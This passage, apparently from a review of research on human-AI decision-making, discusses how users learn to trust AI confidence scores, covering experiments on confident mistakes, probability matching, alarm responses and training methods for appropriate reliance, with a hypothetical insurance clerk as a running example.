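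In a follow-up, *Impact of robot failures and feedback on real-time trust*, Desai, Kaniarasu and colleagues (2013) measured trust during the run. A questionnaire given only at the end can hide earlier changes in trust, and the order of events may also bias the answers. According to Tolmeijer and colleagues, early unreliability affected trust more than later unreliability did. However, driving a robot differs from checking answers because a failure can leave the driver with an immediate problem to solve.

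All of these experiments are at least five years old. Newer systems are more accurate, but this matters little to the results because Nourani and Tolmeijer simulated their AIs. However, people who now use chatbots every day may start with different expectations. More recently, *Oops, I Did It Again (But I Know It)* (Tabatabaei, Kostakos and Johal, 2026) examined the order of failures by robots that work alongside people. There appears to be no replication from 2025 or 2026 that varies when an AI's confidence scores mislead its users.

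### Five confident mistakes

Dhuliawala, Zouhar and colleagues (2023), in *A Diachronic Perspective on User Trust in AI under Uncertainty*, came closest to such an experiment. In each of 60 trials, participants saw a question, an AI's answer and the AI's confidence score. They bet between 0 and 10 cents on whether the answer was right, winning or losing that amount, and then learned whether the AI had been right. The questions were invented so that nobody could know or look up the answers, which left the confidence scores as the only useful guide.

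For the 39 people in the control group, the AI was right about 70% of the time throughout. Its confidence scores ranged from 45% to 85% when it was right and from 20% to 55% when it was wrong. Another 30 people saw ten trials of this kind, then five in which the AI was wrong with scores between 70% and 100%, and then 45 more normal trials.

The five mistakes had effects long after they were over. Over the session, people who saw them bet an average of 5 cents and judged 78% of answers correctly, while the control group bet 7 cents and judged 89% correctly. A separate analysis comparing each person's bets before and after the mistakes estimated a drop of 1.4 cents. After trial 15, people who had seen the mistakes earned about 4.0 cents a trial, while the control group earned 5.2.

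Dhuliawala and colleagues repeated the experiment with one, three, seven and nine confident mistakes:

| Confident mistakes | Average bet, up to trial 40 | Average bet, after trial 40 | Judgments correct, up to trial 40 | Judgments correct, after trial 40 | Earnings per trial |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6.6¢ | 6.8¢ | 92% | 92% | 5.3¢ |
| 1 | 6.2¢ | 6.4¢ | 87% | 88% | 4.8¢ |
| 3 | 5.9¢ | 5.9¢ | 84% | 82% | 5.0¢ |
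| 5 | 5.4¢ | 5.3¢ | 86% | 90% | 4.0¢ |
| 7 | 5.5¢ | 5.5¢ | 80% | 86% | 3.7¢ |
| 9 | 5.6¢ | 5.8¢ | 72% | 84% | 2.9¢ |

The control group's figure differs slightly because the earnings for this comparison start at trial 19. Each group had only 27 to 39 people, so small differences between neighbouring rows mean little. For a single mistake, the estimated drop in bets was half a cent and could have been due to chance.

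After five mistakes, participants' accuracy at judging whether the AI was right recovered from 86% to 90%, almost as good as the control group's, but their bets on those judgments stayed low, at 5.4 and then 5.3 cents. The groups with seven and nine mistakes showed the same pattern.

That caution cost participants money. A correct bet won as much as an incorrect one lost, so someone who judged 90% of answers correctly and always bet the maximum would earn an average of 8 cents a trial, twice what the five-mistake group earned.

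The bets measure trust in the AI only indirectly, although Dhuliawala and colleagues use them as a direct measure. A participant who was certain that an answer was wrong could bet 10 cents that it was wrong. A low bet therefore means that she was unsure whether the answer was right. She may have had less faith in all the AI's answers or only in its confidence scores, and an average bet can't distinguish between the two.

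### Does the persistence show a first impression?

Someone who gave all the evidence equal weight would also have bet cautiously over the 45 trials, so low bets alone don't show that people held on to an early belief. In the normal trials, every answer with a score above 55% was right. A participant would typically have seen two or three right answers at 70% or more before the five mistakes, and about 12 more afterwards. By the end, about 74% of the answers they had seen at these scores would have been right, compared with 100% for the control group.

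The persistence of the low bets is evidence against fast error correction. If people had learned about these high scores with a constant learning rate of 0.2, the 12 later successes would have brought their belief back to about 95%. Averaging, slower learning, discounting or caution after losing money could each explain the low bets.

The mistakes may also have been more surprising than they would be in an office. The control AI's scores had an AUROC of about 0.96, far better than most real systems. Participants had just learned that high scores were completely reliable when the AI gave five wrong answers in a row with high scores. Someone used to an AI whose answers are sometimes wrong at 90% confidence would have less reason to change her mind about the scores after the same mistakes.

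Everyone who saw five confident mistakes saw them at trials 11 to 15, after ten normal trials had already given them a first impression. No group saw them late in the session, so the experiment can't show that early mistakes do more harm than late ones. It does show that the effects of confident mistakes persist, but it could only test this over a short period, since the average session took under seven minutes.

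### Misleading scores or plain errors?

The five confident mistakes lowered the AI's accuracy as well as making its scores misleading, so people might have reacted to the errors alone. Dhuliawala and colleagues also tested misleading scores without errors. Forty people saw five correct answers at trials 11 to 15, with scores between 10% and 40%. The AI was more accurate than usual in these trials, yet people's bets were reliably lower than in the control group. Bets fell less than after confident mistakes, but earnings fell almost as far, to 4.2 cents a trial.

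This experiment is the clearest evidence that misleading confidence can have lasting effects of its own. However, it didn't include a group that saw five extra errors with low scores, which would have shown how much harm properly signaled errors do.

People also became more cautious about other kinds of question. In two further groups, the AI answered both trivia and mathematics questions but made its confident mistakes on only one type. Bets fell by 0.94 cents on that type and by 0.53 cents on the other. The difference was reliable, which suggests that participants noticed which type was affected, but they still became warier of the AI's scores on the other type. If the clerk's AI makes several confident mistakes about flood damage, she may therefore become less sure of its scores on theft claims too.

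A statistical model that predicted people's next bet from only the current confidence score was off by 2.9 cents on average, while one that also used their earlier behaviour was off by 2.0 cents. The most useful part of that earlier behaviour was a person's average bet so far, which partly reflects how cautious they are, so the improvement can't all be due to experience with the AI.

In an experiment reported in *Adjust for Trust*, people rated their trust in the AI after learning the outcome of each of 30 problems. When their own first answer differed from the AI's, they were much more likely to switch to its answer if they had reported high trust after the previous problem. In these disagreements, doctors rejected 68% of the AI's correct diagnoses when their trust was low, compared with 40% at other times. They accepted 26% of its wrong diagnoses when their trust was high, compared with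 8% when their trust was lower.

These figures combine decisions by different people, and doctors who distrust AI in general contribute more of the low-trust cases. The figures therefore don't prove that a recent error caused each rejection. But they suggest that if early errors lastingly reduce a user's trust, she may reject correct answers in cases where the AI could have improved on her own judgment.

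### First impressions of the scores themselves

There is reasonable evidence that early experience of an AI's accuracy can outweigh later experience, at least among people who can recognise errors without help. It comes mainly from one experiment with an extreme design, in which the classifier went from always wrong to always right or the reverse. Tolmeijer and colleagues found that people can also recover from a bad start within a week.

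No experiment has established the same for confidence scores. Li and Steyvers's participants met an overconfident AI on their first trial and still corrected for it within 50 trials, so people can revise a mistaken first interpretation of the scores when every later outcome contradicts it. But those scores were misleading in the same way throughout, so the experiment doesn't show what happens when scores mislead at first and then become reliable, which is the case where a lasting first impression would do harm.

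It's also unknown whether a bad start would lower the clerk's baseline trust or her confidence sensitivity. People's judgments recovered after the confident mistakes in Dhuliawala's study, which suggests that they can learn to use the scores again, but a low bet could result from either change.

A direct test would give everyone the same 60 answers and confidence scores, but place five wrong answers with high scores near the beginning for half the participants and near the end for the rest. Both groups would then judge further answers without learning the outcomes, and state how likely each was to be right. If people learn by error correction with a constant learning rate, those who saw the mistakes late will trust high scores less. If first impressions dominate, those who saw the mistakes early will trust high scores less. Comparing the stated probabilities at low and high scores would show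 whether baseline trust or sensitivity to the scores had changed.

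## From a learned probability to a choice

Suppose the clerk has learned, correctly, that answers marked 80% are right 65% of the time. She still has to decide whether to accept the next one. Another clerk with the same belief might sensibly decide differently because mistakes have worse consequences for her, or might just use what she knows poorly. So their choices alone don't reliably show what either has learned about the scores.

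### The acceptance threshold

Let q be the chance that the AI's answer is right, given everything the clerk knows about the claim. On a yes-or-no question, rejecting the answer means choosing the other one, which is right with probability 1 − q. If accepting a wrong answer costs C_A and rejecting a right one costs C_R, accepting has an expected cost of (1 − q)C_A and rejecting has an expected cost of qC_R. She should accept when the first is smaller, which means when:

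$$q>\frac{C_A}{C_A+C_R}$$

With equal costs, the threshold is 50%.

Her own reading of the policy affects the rule through q. Suppose the AI's accuracy at the score shown is a, her own accuracy is h, and their errors are independent. The odds that the AI is right start at a/(1 − a). Her reading multiplies them by h/(1 − h) if it agrees with the AI and divides them by the same number if it disagrees. If she and the AI disagree and the costs are equal, she should follow whichever is more accurate at that score.

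Now suppose the office loses $900 when it wrongly refuses a claim, because of appeals and legal fees, and $300 when it wrongly pays one. The threshold for accepting the answer "not covered" is 900/1,200, or 75%, while for "covered" it is 25%. Assume that the clerk's own reading is right 70% of the time and that the scores are equally reliable for both answers. When the AI answers "not covered" with a score of 80%, her options look like this:

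| What she goes by | Chance the AI is right | Expected cost of refusing | Expected cost of paying | Cheaper choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The score at face value | 80% | $180 | $240 | Refuse |
| The score as she has learned it | 65% | $315 | $195 | Pay |
| The learned score, and her reading agrees | 81% | $169 | $244 | Refuse |
| The learned score, and her reading disagrees | 44% | $501 | $133 | Pay |

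If she had no reading of her own and took the score at face value, she would refuse these claims and lose an average of $120 more per claim than if she paid. In the second row, she should pay even though she thinks the AI is probably right. Someone who saw only that she rejected a 65% answer might wrongly conclude that she distrusted the AI.

A mistaken belief does harm only if it puts her on the wrong side of the threshold. Answers marked 60% are right half the time, but both figures are below the 75% threshold for a "not covered" answer. If she has no judgment of her own to go on, she should therefore pay whether or not she has learned that the true figure is 50%.

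Often she can also check an answer more thoroughly before deciding. Suppose a full check costs $30 of her time and still leaves a 5% chance of error, and any mistake now costs $300. Checking then costs $45 on average, and accepting without a check costs less only if the AI is more than 85% likely to be right. With her AI, she would accept the answers marked 100% and check the rest.

### Probability matching

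People often don't follow the best rule even when they know the probabilities. In a standard experiment, a green light comes on in 70% of trials and a red one in 30%, in random order, and participants earn money for each correct prediction. They should predict green every time, which psychologists call maximizing. Many people instead use probability matching, predicting green on about 70% of trials and red on the rest.

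A matcher is right when she predicts green and green comes on, or predicts red and red comes on. If p is the probability of the likelier option, her expected accuracy is p² + (1 − p)²:

| Probability of the likelier option | Maximizing | Matching | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 60% | 52% | 8 points |
| 70% | 70% | 58% | 12 points |
| 80% | 80% | 68% | 12 points |
| 90% | 90% | 82% | 8 points |

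The loss equals (2p − 1)(1 − p) and peaks at 12.5 percentage points when p = 0.75. If the clerk knew her AI's accuracy at each score perfectly but had no evidence of her own, she would be right on 58% of claims by matching and 64% by accepting every answer.

Probability matching troubles economists because attitudes to risk can't explain it. Predicting red means giving up a 70% chance of a prize for a 30% chance of the same prize, which is worse whatever a person's attitude to risk. In *An Economist's Perspective on Probability Matching*, Vulkan (2000) surveyed the experiments on repeated choices between two options and found conflicting views about what the term means and whether the data are valid.

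Part of the dispute is whether people still match when they have good reasons and enough time to stop. In *A Re-Examination of Probability Matching and Rational Choice*, Shanks, Tunney and McCarthy (2002) gave participants large payments, regular feedback and long practice. Each of these helped participants maximize, and many ended up doing so. *Probability Matching, Fast and Slow* (Koehler and James, 2014) reports that participants in that study saw, after every 50 trials, how often they had been right and how often the best strategy would have been right. It also reports that 6 of 16 participants in the first experiment, which had 300 trials, at some point chose the likelier option at least 50 times in a row, as did 8 of 12 in the second, which had 1,800 trials.

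Shanks and colleagues see their results as support for rational choice theory, while Koehler and James are struck by how long people took to find such a simple strategy. Both readings fit the results. The effect of practice may also be smaller than it appears, since someone who chose the likelier option at a constant rate of 95% would have about a 73% chance of producing such a run in 300 trials and would almost certainly produce one in 1,800. At 20 claims a day, the clerk would need 90 working days to make 1,800 decisions.

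### Why people match

One explanation is that people are looking for a pattern. If the lights followed a hidden sequence, someone who worked it out would predict green exactly as often as it appeared and would always be right. Gaissmaier and Schooler (2008), in *The smart potential behind probability matching*, found some support for this. Participants first predicted a random sequence and then, without a break, one that contained a pattern. Those who had matched in the random part were more likely to find the pattern.

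Other matchers in the same study seemed to use a shortcut, repeating a prediction if it was right and switching if it was wrong. In a task with two outcomes, this means predicting whatever happened last, so they predicted each outcome about as often as it occurred. In one of the two experiments, people who used this shortcut had lower working memory capacity.

Koehler and James (2009), in *Probability matching in choice under uncertainty*, tested whether people match only when they can find or use a pattern. They told 120 students that a computer had drawn 40 marbles at random from a bag, 30 of one colour and 10 of another. Half the students saw the marbles one by one, and the others learned only the totals. All the students then guessed the colours of 20 more marbles for 50 cents per correct guess. Half guessed one marble at a time. The rest only said how many times they would guess each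 colour, so they could not exploit a pattern. No one saw any outcomes while guessing.

Matching was about equally common in every version. Of the 102 students in the analysis, 46 matched exactly and only 14 maximized. Koehler and James compared each student's guesses with her own estimate of the proportions in the bag, so mistaken beliefs can't explain the result. A student who expected 75% of the marbles to be green and guessed green 75% of the time could expect to earn $6.25, compared with $7.50 if she always guessed green.

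The students later read descriptions of both strategies and ranked them by expected earnings. Of the 46 exact matchers, 18 ranked maximizing higher. Koehler and James conclude that matching is a first intuition that people can overrule if they think of the alternative. A second study with 121 students in the analysis gave nearly the same result, although these students knew the exact contents of the bag and played for imaginary money.

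People may match probabilities because they think about a whole series at once. Told that a die has seven green sides and three red ones, they expect seven greens in ten rolls and then predict green seven times. In a 2011 experiment that Koehler and James describe in their review, participants predicted the outcomes of either one game played ten times or ten different games, always with a 70% chance of one outcome. Exact matching was less common with different games than with the repeated game (3% of participants versus 38%), and maximizing, or always predicting the likelier outcome, was more common (70% versus 44%).

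This is encouraging for the clerk, because each of her claims is different. It also suggests a drawback to the table of accuracy by score. A line such as "26 of 40 answers right" describes a series, and might lead her to accept about 26 of the next 40. In another of these experiments, participants who first thought about how many of ten rolls would come up each colour matched more than those who first thought about which colour was more likely on a single roll. Nobody appears to have tested whether the wording of a table like the clerk's has the same effect.

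None of these explanations covers everyone. Koehler and James found that matchers scored lower than maximizers on a test of people's tendency to question their first answer. But in a financial game in *To maximize or randomize?* (Lo, Marlowe and Zhang, 2021), people mixed their choices more if they had taken statistics classes or thought they had found a pattern.

People can also appear to match probabilities without intending to. *Exploration and recency as the main proximate causes of probability matching* attributes this to trying out the other option and to giving recent outcomes too much weight. Users who see whether every answer was right, as the clerk does, gain nothing by trying the other option, so giving recent outcomes too much weight is a more plausible cause in her case. Suppose she accepts an answer whenever she thinks it is more than 50% likely to be right, but learns by error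 correction with a learning rate of 0.2. For answers that are right 65% of the time, her belief would be below 50% about one time in six. She would then reject those answers, even though she was following the best rule given her belief at the time.

### Responding to alarms

Alarms raise the same problem as AI answers, because an operator has to decide whether to act on a signal that is only sometimes right. If nothing distinguishes one alarm from another, she should respond to all of them if the share of true alarms is above her threshold, and to none otherwise.

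In *Human Probability Matching Behaviour In Response To Alarms Of Varying Reliability* (Bliss, Gilson and Deaton, 1995), 138 students worked on a demanding task that was interrupted by alarms. Depending on the condition, 25%, 50% or 75% of the alarms were true. About 90% of the students responded to alarms about as often as the alarms were true, and about 10% responded to all of them or none.

These students may not have been choosing at random, because two other strategies would also have produced an intermediate overall response rate. The alarms differed in urgency, with different colours and sounds, so a student could have answered the urgent ones and ignored the others. A student could also have responded only when the main task left her time, since an interruption is more disruptive at some moments than at others.

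Manzey, Gérard and Wiczorek (2014), in *Decision-making and response strategies in interaction with alarms*, used a better design in four experiments with 256 participants. The share of true alarms ranged from 10% to 90%. In the first experiment, participants couldn't check alarms, and when half or fewer were true, most participants used one of two strategies that left many alarms unanswered. In the second, participants ignored far fewer alarms because they could check the underlying data, even though checking took time away from another task. Making the check take more work didn't change this, but adding another task did.

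An operator who can't check whether alarms are true but responds to only some of them is either choosing partly at random or using cues unrelated to whether they are true. If she can check, responding to only some may be right. Consistent with this, a 2003 review by Bliss, cited by Manzey and colleagues, found that responding to all alarms or none was rare (0 to 12% of people) in studies where people could check them, but reached 52% where they couldn't.

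### When rejecting 30% is sensible

The same objection applies to AI advice. A person with evidence of her own may have good reason to reject 30% of the answers of an AI that is right 70% of the time. These three users all do so, for 100 answers of which 70 are right:

| User | Right answers rejected | Wrong answers rejected | Correct decisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rejects at random | 21 | 9 | 58 |
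| Has useful evidence | 10 | 20 | 80 |
| Always knows the answer | 0 | 30 | 100 |

All three users look like probability matchers if the researcher counts only rejections. She can tell them apart by comparing the AI's accuracy on the answers each user accepted with its accuracy on the answers they rejected. The AI is 70% accurate on both for the first user, while for the second it is 86% accurate on accepted answers and 33% on rejected ones.

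That comparison is harder to interpret when a user's evidence is weak. A researcher can then remove the evidence, as Li and Steyvers did by showing equal numbers of dots. Different responses to the same score then can't reflect knowledge of the case. The researcher can also show the same case twice, far enough apart that people don't remember it. People guided by evidence should respond the same way both times more often than people choosing at random.

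To judge people's decisions, a researcher also needs to know how good they could have been. Guo and colleagues compare a person's results with two figures. The baseline is the accuracy of always following the AI or always following one's own judgment, whichever is better. The benchmark is the accuracy of someone who makes the best possible choice between the two in every case.

The clerk is right on 70% of claims, which is the baseline, and her AI is right on 64%. If their errors are independent, she reaches the benchmark by following the AI in disagreements only when its score is 100%. She is then right 74% of the time, so perfect use of the AI gains her only four percentage points. If she knew how likely the AI was to be right in each disagreement but followed it with that same probability, she would be right 69.9% of the time and lose the entire gain.

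Guo and colleagues divide a person's shortfall from the benchmark into two parts. Reliance loss comes from following the AI too often or too rarely. What they call discrimination loss comes from following it on the wrong cases. It concerns the person's choices, not how well the AI's scores separate right answers from wrong ones. The matching clerk would follow the AI in 43% of disagreements, when the best rate is 15%. Of her 4.1-point shortfall, 1.4 points would be reliance loss and 2.7 discrimination loss. The discrimination loss would make it look as if she couldn't recognise when the AI was better than she was, although in this example she knows that exactly. The method is useful for measuring how much a user loses, but it can't separate poor knowledge from poor use of good knowledge.

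### Belief and choice in a fitted model

The same problem affects the estimates from the dots experiment, because the model that Li and Steyvers fitted assumes probability matching, with an 80% belief leading to acceptance 80% of the time. A more general model adds a number θ for how decisively people act on their beliefs. With b for baseline trust, w for confidence sensitivity and c for the score, as before, it becomes:

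$$\log\frac{P(\text{accept})}{P(\text{reject})}=\theta\left(b+w\,\log\frac{c}{1-c}\right)$$

With θ = 1, this is Li and Steyvers's assumption. As θ grows, the person comes closer to always choosing the likelier option, and below 1 her choices are noisier than matching. For a given set of beliefs, choices reveal only the products θb and θw. With the overconfident AI, the fitted values on the last trial were about −1.9 and 2.8, and these three people would all produce them:

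| θ | Confidence sensitivity (w) | Belief about an answer marked 70% |
|---|---|---|
| 0.35 | 8 | 79% |
| 1 | 2.8 | 62% |
| 2.8 | 1 | 54% |

The first has learned the ideal sensitivity of 8 but chooses erratically. The third thinks accuracy rises only as fast as the scores suggest but chooses decisively. The order of the trials helps somewhat to tell them apart, because in the model people learn from the gap between the outcome and their belief, whatever they chose. But the model has four adjustable learning rates, which could hide much of the difference.

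The estimated cut-off is less affected by the assumption about matching, because θ doesn't change the score at which perceived accuracy is 50%. All three people in the table have a cut-off of 66%. The evidence that participants corrected for scores that were too high or too low therefore doesn't depend on this assumption, although the conclusion that their sensitivity stayed at about a third of the ideal does depend on it.

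Matching by itself can't explain why participants fell short of the best possible accuracy. With the standard pattern, someone who had learned the ideal mapping and matched would have been right about 96% of the time, compared with 97% for a maximizer, because most of the scores left almost no doubt about the answer. Participants reached 86%. They may have had less accurate beliefs or been careless. Someone who knew the best cut-off but answered at random on 23% of trials would also have reached 86%.

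Changing the payments could separate sensitivity from decisiveness. If accepting a wrong answer cost three cents and rejecting a right one cost one cent, participants should accept only answers they think are at least 75% likely to be right. Someone whose old cut-off was a score of 50% should move it to 75% if her sensitivity is 1, to about 60% if it is 2.8, and to only 53% if it is 8. If she fully accounts for the costs, the size of the move depends on her sensitivity and not on θ. A strict matcher wouldn't move the cut-off at all. The scores would have to appear in whole percentages, since rounding to the nearest 10% would hide the smallest of these moves.

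Asking people for a probability as well as a choice would also help, though stated probabilities have their own problems, such as people leaving a slider at its starting position.

It matters whether θ changes with practice, because seeing outcomes can change people's choices even when they already know the probabilities. In a 2007 experiment by Newell and Rakow, which Koehler and James describe, participants knew the exact probabilities before making any predictions, yet those who saw the outcomes moved closer to maximizing than those who didn't. In the dots experiment, fitted sensitivity rose from about 0.5 to 2.8 over 50 trials with feedback. Some of that rise may have come from participants acting more decisively on their beliefs, which may have changed less than the fitted model indicates.

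## Training people before they use the scores

The clerk is most likely to misread her AI's scores in her first weeks, while she is still learning what they mean. Her office could teach her some of this before she handles a live claim. From least preparation to most, it could explain what a confidence score is, show her how accurate this AI is at each score, describe the kinds of claim it tends to get wrong, or let her practise on old claims the supervisor has already ruled on.

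### What a confidence score is

The simplest lesson is a single page that explains what confidence scores and calibration are and warns that many AIs are poorly calibrated. Chiang and Yin (2022), in *Exploring the Effects of Machine Learning Literacy Interventions on Laypeople's Reliance*, studied how lessons in machine learning affect how laypeople rely on it.

The clerk can't learn from a general lesson whether her own AI's scores are too high or too low. If she remembers the definition but forgets the warning, the lesson may also strengthen her habit of taking scores at face value.

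Explaining probabilities doesn't seem to be enough to make people use them well. The novices who judged blood cells in *Miscalibrated AI Improves Human Calibration* began with a short lesson on judging probabilities, and they knew that confident mistakes would sharply reduce their chance of a bonus. They were still far too confident in their own judgments over the next 100 trials. People may find it easier to apply such a lesson to an AI's scores, though.

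### How this AI's scores relate to its accuracy

Professionals want to know about the particular system they will be using. *Teaching Humans When To Defer to a Classifier via Exemplars* (Mozannar, Satyanarayan and Sontag, 2021) cites a 2019 study in which Cai and colleagues worked with 21 pathologists to draw up guidelines on what clinicians want to know about an AI before they use it. A study like this can show what people want to know, but not whether knowing it improves their decisions.

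In *Effective Human-AI Teams via Learned Natural Language Rules and Onboarding*, Mozannar, Lee and colleagues (2023) gave a "human-AI card" to people who had to spot traffic lights in blurred road photos. Cai's work helped inspire the card, which listed the AI's inputs and outputs, the source of its training data, and the average accuracy of the AI (78%) and of people (72%). It also gave the AI's accuracy on several kinds of photo, such as 62% on those with one to four traffic lights and 86% on those with none. The AI displayed a confidence score with each answer, but the card didn't give the AI's accuracy at each score. The clerk's office would need to add those figures.

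All participants read the card, so the experiment can't show whether it helped. Some evidence suggests that giving people a single accuracy figure has little effect. In *Why is 'Chicago' deceptive?* (Lai, Liu and Tan, 2020), people judged, with various kinds of AI help, whether hotel reviews were genuine. Telling some of them that the AI was about 86% accurate didn't reliably improve their judgments. Mozannar and colleagues describe a 2019 experiment by Yin and others in which a stated accuracy figure affected people's trust in an AI, but the effect faded quickly once they saw the AI at work.

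This kind of lesson can also backfire. People who learned that an AI's scores were miscalibrated, for example, came to distrust the AI itself. A clerk who reads that a score of 80% means the AI is right 65% of the time at least knows how much to adjust the score. Neither of the accuracy-figure experiments tested a statement that specific.

### Where the AI fails

The clerk's AI might do badly on flood damage, whatever confidence score it gives. If so, the table of accuracy by score will mislead her on those claims, so she also needs to know about the exception. An office with thousands of old claims has to decide which exceptions to teach, and Mozannar and colleagues developed a method for choosing them in 2021.

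They assume that a person starts with some habit of following or ignoring the AI, and that each lesson changes this habit only for cases similar to the one she studied. A lesson therefore consists of an example and a region of similar cases around it. The method works as follows:

1. For every old case, work out whether the person or the AI is more likely to be right. That determines whether she should follow the AI.
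2. Consider each case as a possible example, with regions of different sizes around it. Keep only regions in which a large enough share of the cases call for the same choice.
3. For each remaining candidate, calculate how many errors people would make if they applied the lesson inside the region and kept their old habit everywhere else.
4. Add the lesson that leaves the fewest errors, and repeat until there are enough lessons.

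If D is the set of lessons chosen so far, L is the total error, z is the new example and γ sets the size of its region, each round solves:

$$(z,\gamma)=\arg\min_{z_i,\,\gamma_i}\;L\bigl(D\cup\{(z_i,\gamma_i)\}\bigr)$$

Suppose the office has records of 100 flood claims, on which the AI is right 40% of the time and clerks 70%, and 200 travel claims, on which the AI is right 95% of the time and clerks 75%. If new clerks tend to accept every answer, a lesson on flood claims would prevent 30 errors and a lesson on travel claims would prevent none, so the office should teach the flood lesson first. If new clerks tend to ignore the AI, the travel lesson would prevent 40 errors and the flood lesson would prevent none.

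Choosing lessons one at a time may miss the best combination. But if every case in a region calls for the same choice, and people learn as the model assumes, the method achieves at least 63% of the largest error reduction possible with the same number of lessons. Its results depend more on knowing where people make mistakes than on knowing their starting habits. In simulations with 30 lessons, learners ended 6.4 percentage points below the best possible accuracy when the designers knew both, 6.9 points below when the designers didn't know the habits, and 13.5 points below when the designers didn't know where people made mistakes.

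The researchers then tried the method on 150 online workers, who answered questions about short passages and could hand any question to a simulated AI. The AI was always right on some topics and always wrong on others. A third of the workers studied nine chosen examples. For each one, they answered the question, learned the right answer and the AI's, and saw two more examples from near the edge of the region, which called for opposite choices. They then wrote down a rule. In the test afterward, they couldn't see the AI's answer before handing over a question.

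Of these 50 workers, 25 wrote rules that named the right topics. Others wrote rules that were too broad, for example that the AI was good at questions about people when it was good only at questions about musicians. On a 100-point measure of how well answers matched the correct wording, workers with accurate rules scored 62.8 and the rest scored 53.5. More careful workers may have both written better rules and answered better, which could explain some of the gap.

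Taken together, the taught workers scored 58.2, compared with 57.6 for a group that had no lessons but could see the AI's answer before deciding whether to use it. This comparison is hard to interpret because the groups saw different information. The scores on questions handed to the AI are more informative. Workers with accurate rules scored only 53.4 on these questions. They would have scored close to 100 if they had followed their rules consistently, because they would have handed over only topics on which the AI was always right.

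In their 2023 study, Mozannar and colleagues worked out the rule so that people didn't have to. They first recorded how 25 people did the traffic-light task without the AI and how often they chose the AI's answer. From this, an algorithm found ten groups of similar photos in which people's usual choice between their own answer and the AI's made them less accurate. A language model then described each group in words. The algorithm repeatedly looked for photos outside the group that fitted the description and photos inside it that didn't, and had the model revise the description to make it more precise. For example, the model changed "the highway during the night" to an uncongested highway at night, because the first version had left out that there were no cars.

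In each lesson, participants judged a photo from the group, learned whether they and the AI were right, and then saw the description, more photos, both accuracy rates and advice on whether to use the AI. They repeated the lessons they had got wrong. Each condition had about 50 people, who were tested on 20 photos:

| Condition | Accuracy | Seconds per photo |
|---|---|---|
| Person alone | 78.5% | 5.4 |
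| With the AI, no lessons | 77.2% | 7.8 |
| With the AI, after the lessons | 82.6% | 5.9 |
| With the AI, after practice without descriptions | 80.4% | 6.8 |
| With the AI, after the lessons, with advice on screen | 79.9% | 7.6 |
| With the AI, no lessons, with advice on screen | 81.4% | 8.7 |

The AI alone was right 79.0% of the time. Only people given the full lessons did reliably better than people who used the AI without lessons. It's less certain that the descriptions caused the improvement. The group that practised without descriptions scored 2.2 points lower, which could be chance, and it also practised on photos chosen by a different algorithm.

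The same approach had no effect on multiple-choice exam questions, where people scored 75.0% with an AI and no lessons and 74.4% after the lessons. The AI was GPT-3.5, a language model from 2022, which gave a one-sentence explanation for each answer. Mozannar and colleagues note that these explanations often expressed uncertainty, so people may already have had the warning they needed. On-screen advice without lessons seemed to lower accuracy, to 69.8%, but the drop wasn't statistically reliable after correction for the number of comparisons.

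### Practice on chosen cases

Practice can also teach people the task itself. Lai and colleagues wanted people to learn the patterns a model had found in fake hotel reviews, so that they could spot fakes without the model's help. Some participants read guidelines, for example that fake reviews use more superlatives. Others judged ten example reviews and after each one saw the right answer, the model's answer and the words that had most influenced the model. One group had both guidelines and examples. The researchers chose the examples either at random or with algorithms designed to cover the most important words.

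After training, the 480 participants each judged 20 new reviews without help. All the trained groups did better than the untrained one, but they were right only about 60% of the time, while the model was right 86% of the time. Only the guidelines on their own and the randomly chosen examples on their own gave a reliable improvement over no training. About 90% of the people who had both guidelines and examples called the tutorial useful, although their improvement was not quite reliable. How much clerks like their training is therefore not a good measure of how well it works.

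The model had classified all ten of the selected examples correctly. That does no harm if people will later work without the model, but it would prepare them badly for using its confidence scores. A clerk who practised on ten claims and saw the AI get all ten right would learn nothing about when to doubt it.

A more recent study suggests that practice can help people use correct advice. He, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Tool and tutor?*, taught medical trainees at a Chinese hospital to diagnose lung cancer from scans. After a lecture, the trainees watched a 25-minute video workshop on ten real cases. For half of them, the workshop included an AI's output, which outlined the suspicious area, gave the probability that it was malignant and listed seven measurements. All 336 trainees then diagnosed 30 scans, and half of each group had the AI's help:

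| AI in the workshop | AI during diagnosis | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| No | No | 67.8% |
| Yes | No | 71.0% |
| No | Yes | 75.5% |
| Yes | Yes | 81.3% |

Training with the AI improved people's diagnoses even when they later worked without it, and the benefit was larger when they had its help. The AI was right on 25 of the 30 scans. On those scans, trainees who had its help went against its advice in 15.5% of cases if they had also trained with it, and in 22.8% if they had not. This accounts for the whole difference in accuracy between the two groups. On the five scans where the AI was wrong, both groups went against its advice about two-thirds of the time.

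He and colleagues nevertheless conclude that training with the AI made trainees better at deciding both when to follow it and when to overrule it. They base the claim about overruling on a further analysis that counted the AI as diagnosing cancer only if it gave a probability of at least 95%. On the scans the AI got wrong under this stricter threshold, people who had trained with it gave a different diagnosis 81% of the time, compared with 71% for the others.

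But the stricter reading counts many of the AI's correct warnings as mistakes. The number of decisions in the analysis implies that the AI was now "wrong" on 13 scans instead of five. At least eight of those must be cancers that it had given a probability between 50% and 95%. A trainee who saw "80%" and diagnosed cancer would count as overruling the AI, even though she had followed it. The study is therefore good evidence that training with an AI helps people accept its correct advice, but weak evidence that it helps them catch its errors.

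It is also unclear whether the trainees learned about the AI, because they became better at reading scans too. In a second experiment with 240 trainees, one group's workshop showed only the suspicious area and the AI's probability. These trainees later diagnosed scans more accurately without the AI than a group that had trained without it (82.4% compared with 77.8%), but their confidence did not match their accuracy any better. Another group used the AI for the first 15 scans and then worked alone. They were right on 87.7% of the remaining scans, and their confidence matched their accuracy more closely.

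### When practice shows too many errors

An office might want to have the clerk practise on many of the AI's mistakes. *To Err Is AI!* (He, Bharos and Gadiraju, 2024) reports a similar experiment with 234 people who judged hotel reviews. Participants judged ten reviews with an AI's help, did eight practice reviews, then judged ten more. During practice, most of them had to "debug" the AI by deciding whether its answer was right and correcting its explanation, which highlighted the words that had influenced the answer. They then learned what they had missed. A comparison group judged the same eight reviews as ordinary cases, without feedback.

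The AI was right on eight of the ten reviews in each main set but on only four of the eight practice reviews. After debugging, people's accuracy fell from 67% to 63%. When they initially disagreed with the AI and it was right, they switched to its answer 30% of the time, down from 38%. Switching fell most among people who saw the AI's wrong answers first.

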